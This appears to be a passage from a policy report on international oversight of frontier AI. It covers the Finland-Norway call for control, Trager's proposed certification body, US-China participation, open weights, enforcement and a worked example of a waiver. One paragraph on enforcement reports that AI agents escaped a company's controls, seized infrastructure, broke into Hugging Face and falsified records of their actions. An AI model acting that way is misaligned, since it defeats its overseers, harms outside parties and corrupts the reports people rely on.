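The proposal with the most political support is also the least specific. Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint statement on September 21, 2026 (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

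The 22 signatories of the official text are European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

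The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Italy and Poland were also missing. Germany and the Netherlands were the only signatories among the five places Trager mentions as links in the chip supply chain.

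The statement does not mention penalties, so a government gave up very little by signing it. Ireland and Singapore have done well as bases for foreign technology companies, and might be more hesitant about a body that could cut off their supply of chips. Stubb would prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but told Politico that the options should stay open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN is involved. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 would take it up.

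Support for the call has grown since. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission as backers a day after the launch. By late October, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS, presumably by joining the same call. Britain has also moved closer. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for a global pact to keep AI under human control, which Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed. Burnham plans to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency, according to Libnanews.

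But the statement is not binding, and it had not produced an institution by early December 2026. Governments still have to agree on capability thresholds and have no common benchmark to adopt. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set their own thresholds for extra caution, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed in November that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

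| Proposal | Who has to meet the standard | Penalty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | Governments | Loss of AI trade, possibly of chips | Members may not want to enforce it |
| Trager's 2026 body | Governments | Loss of AI trade and chips | Published laws reveal little about enforcement |
| Computing-power body | Governments, through data centres | Loss of chips or computing services | Records do not show whether anyone tested the model |
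| LaForge and Orr's market condition | Companies | Loss of sales | Does little about internal use |
| Finland-led statement | Not settled | None so far | Governments have agreed only to explore it |

### Would the United States and China take part?

Neither the United States nor China seems eager to accept outside judgement of its AI rules. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump argues the United States must keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Lagardien (2026) in *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI*. China speaks more favourably of global governance, but that does not mean it would let foreigners certify its regulators.

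Even if the United States and China both wanted stricter rules, each would worry that the other was cheating. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* makes this argument about a coordinated pause, which Washington might not accept if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it. Testing rules are less demanding than a pause, but a waiver for a secret model would still be hard to detect, and fear of one could alone stop either country from joining.

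Trager expects both the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. Both also have their own reasons to want some limits. Lee argues in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI* that an AI system that hacked state institutions or caused social disorder would threaten China's political stability, which its leaders value as highly as catching up with the United States. In November 2024, the two countries agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. If neither wanted to delegate them anyway, the promise was easy to make and is little evidence that they would accept rules that slow their companies down.

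American companies have begun asking for limits too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside evaluators, and OpenAI's leaders have called for shared limits on superintelligence. By early December 2026, their requests had led only to a voluntary accord at the White House, with no new federal law.

Trager's prediction is plausible for a body with mild standards that American officials help to write, but the American exemption from the minimum tax is a discouraging precedent for a body that could penalise the United States.

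### Models that anyone can copy

A trade ban works poorly once a developer has published a model's weights. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so companies in a certified country could download an untested model and use it on their own machines without importing anything through customs. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes the rapid spread of cheap Chinese models with open weights. A French company that built a medical service on one of them would have an uncertified country in its supply chain, and the French government would have to shut the service down.

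Certification can still help before a developer releases a model's weights. The standards could require home regulators to test the model first, and the threat of losing imported chips could persuade a government to apply that rule. A penalty after release could still deter a government from waiving the rule again if its country needs those imports to train each new generation of models, but it would matter less to a country that makes its own chips.

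Some critics object to regulating these models at all. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, says rules like Amodei's impose fixed costs that large developers can absorb but that make no sense for the many small custom models businesses use. A computing threshold would spare most small developers, but it could also miss a small model that someone has adapted for a dangerous purpose, a risk safety advocates have long emphasised.

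### Laws that nobody enforces

Published laws can be read quickly, but FATF's experience with money laundering suggests that they reveal little about enforcement. Both versions of Trager's design partly address this problem. The IAIO would check whether regulators achieve defined results, as FATF does, and the 2026 body would receive data from computing providers and developers. If the data showed a large training run that no regulator had recorded, the body would have a reason to investigate.

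Developers may provide wrong information even when they are honest. In spring 2026, according to Trager, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the company's controls, took over part of its infrastructure, and broke into Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models. They also found a way to falsify the records of their actions. A coordination body that relied on such records could have concluded that nothing was wrong. Independent inspectors would be better able to notice a problem, but the IAIO would normally send them only at the home government's request.

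Trager and colleagues consider making inspections a condition of trade, at least for some countries. They expect this to be controversial. Inspections would also bring back the risk of leaking technical secrets, which is why their proposal relies on home regulators. Members could start with countries whose computing records do not match their regulators' reports, and limit inspectors to checking whether a test took place.

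### The cost of cutting off access

Members, particularly poorer ones, might be reluctant to give up useful products to punish a lenient country. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, doubts that developing countries would join an economic bloc against China if Chinese companies offered them cheaper AI models. McFaul is discussing American pressure, but a safety body would face the same problem if it told a government to stop using a cheap Chinese model or replace it with an expensive one.

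The US restrictions of June 2026 on foreigners' access to Anthropic's models led the company to disable two models for 18 days. The episode shows that a government can cut access quickly when a model runs on a company's own servers. It also suggests that such measures are imprecise. A cloud service cannot easily tell who is behind every account, particularly when other companies resell products built on the model, so a developer that wants to be sure of obeying an order may have to cut off people the government did not mean to reach.

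Toma describes disruption to businesses and governments across Europe, which suggests that the harm to users was considerable. An import ban could cause the same disruption, but members would be imposing it on themselves, and it might have to last for months before a foreign government gave in. However, the June episode was sudden, whereas a coordination body could announce a ban in advance, exempt hospitals and other essential users, and start by blocking only new contracts.

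Europeans could have refused to buy American models, but they could not make the United States supply them on better terms. Austria's attempt to bring Anthropic to the EU was closer to competing for a developer than to disciplining the US government.

Under LaForge and Orr's proposal, a company that passed the test could stay in the market, so members would lose a product only if the company refused. This makes the threat more believable than a ban on everything from a lenient country, including safe models.

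### Standards as a tool of rivalry

A powerful member could use certification to keep out a competitor. Wong and Fedasiuk warn that the spread of China's AI standards would help Chinese companies abroad and raise costs for American ones. They want the United States to help write international rules so that China does not write them alone. This concern gives the United States a reason to join a coordination body, but it might also lead each side to judge a proposed standard by whose companies it favours.

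Rival bodies have already begun to form. China has announced the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 38 countries, to help developing countries adopt AI, according to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*. If it began certifying regulators, a country that failed the IAIO's review could seek approval there instead. The two organisations might then compete for members by lowering their standards, which would recreate regulatory competition among the coordination bodies themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded that AI was too varied, and international politics too complicated, for any global body to handle alone.

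Existing chip controls could also weaken a country's reason to comply with the IAIO. The United States restricts exports for its own strategic reasons, and in late November 2026 lawmakers were negotiating further limits and closer tracking of chips sold abroad, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Trager and colleagues accept that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips, so a country could meet all the IAIO's requirements and still not get them.

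Fair procedures would help. The IAIO's governing board could reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA's does for nuclear technology, while giving other countries a voice. It could publish its reasons for each decision and let a government appeal before losing its certificate. But powerful countries might insist on a veto, which they could use to protect themselves and their allies from penalties.

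### One waiver in two countries

In an invented example, a mid-sized country belongs to the IAIO, and its law requires independent tests before developers release large models. A developer offers to build a data centre, which the government values at $400 million, if its next model can skip the tests. Even a short delay can matter to a developer. When Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying work on a new model by at least six weeks, he called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The country's trade ministry grants the exemption in a confidential contract.

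Reviewers who read the country's statutes find nothing wrong. Months later, the data centre's operator reports a large training run, and IAIO staff notice that the regulator has filed no test results. The regulator replies that the results are confidential. The IAIO fails to get a better answer and withdraws the country's certificate.

Other members then stop sending chips, and the country's other AI companies lose export sales that the government values at $300 million. Assume that the data centre's value to the government is proportional to the number of chips it has received. The effect of the penalty then depends on when the IAIO finds out:

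| Chips delivered before detection | Government's net result if caught | Chance of detection needed to deter the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| None | Loses $300 million | More than 57% |
| 40% | Loses $140 million | More than 74% |
| All | Still gains $100 million | No chance is high enough |

If the IAIO acts early, the government will probably cancel the exemption. The companies losing exports have done nothing wrong and will press ministers to restore the certificate. Ministers can also back down easily by ordering the test and blaming the trade ministry. But if the developer has already published the model's weights, the test comes too late. The government might also choose a lenient evaluator or seek chips from countries outside the IAIO.

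If the United States granted the waiver, detecting it might be easier, since American officials might announce it as a way to beat China. Listing the United States would be much harder, because it would either have a strong voice in the IAIO or have stayed outside it, and members would know that it had threatened to retaliate over the minimum tax.

The trade penalties would also work differently. According to The Korea Times, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 15% for China and 5% for the EU. Members that banned American models would lose access to many of the best models. The Netherlands, South Korea and others could withhold chipmaking equipment and parts, but they would lose some of their largest customers, and chips already in American data centres would keep running. The US government could respond with tariffs or by cutting off access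 to models again.

The IAIO would therefore probably delay a listing, negotiate an exemption, or accept a promise of voluntary tests. Members could achieve more by dealing with the developer directly, as LaForge and Orr suggest. The company would still want to sell in Europe, India and Japan, and might be willing to take a test that Washington had waived in order to do so.
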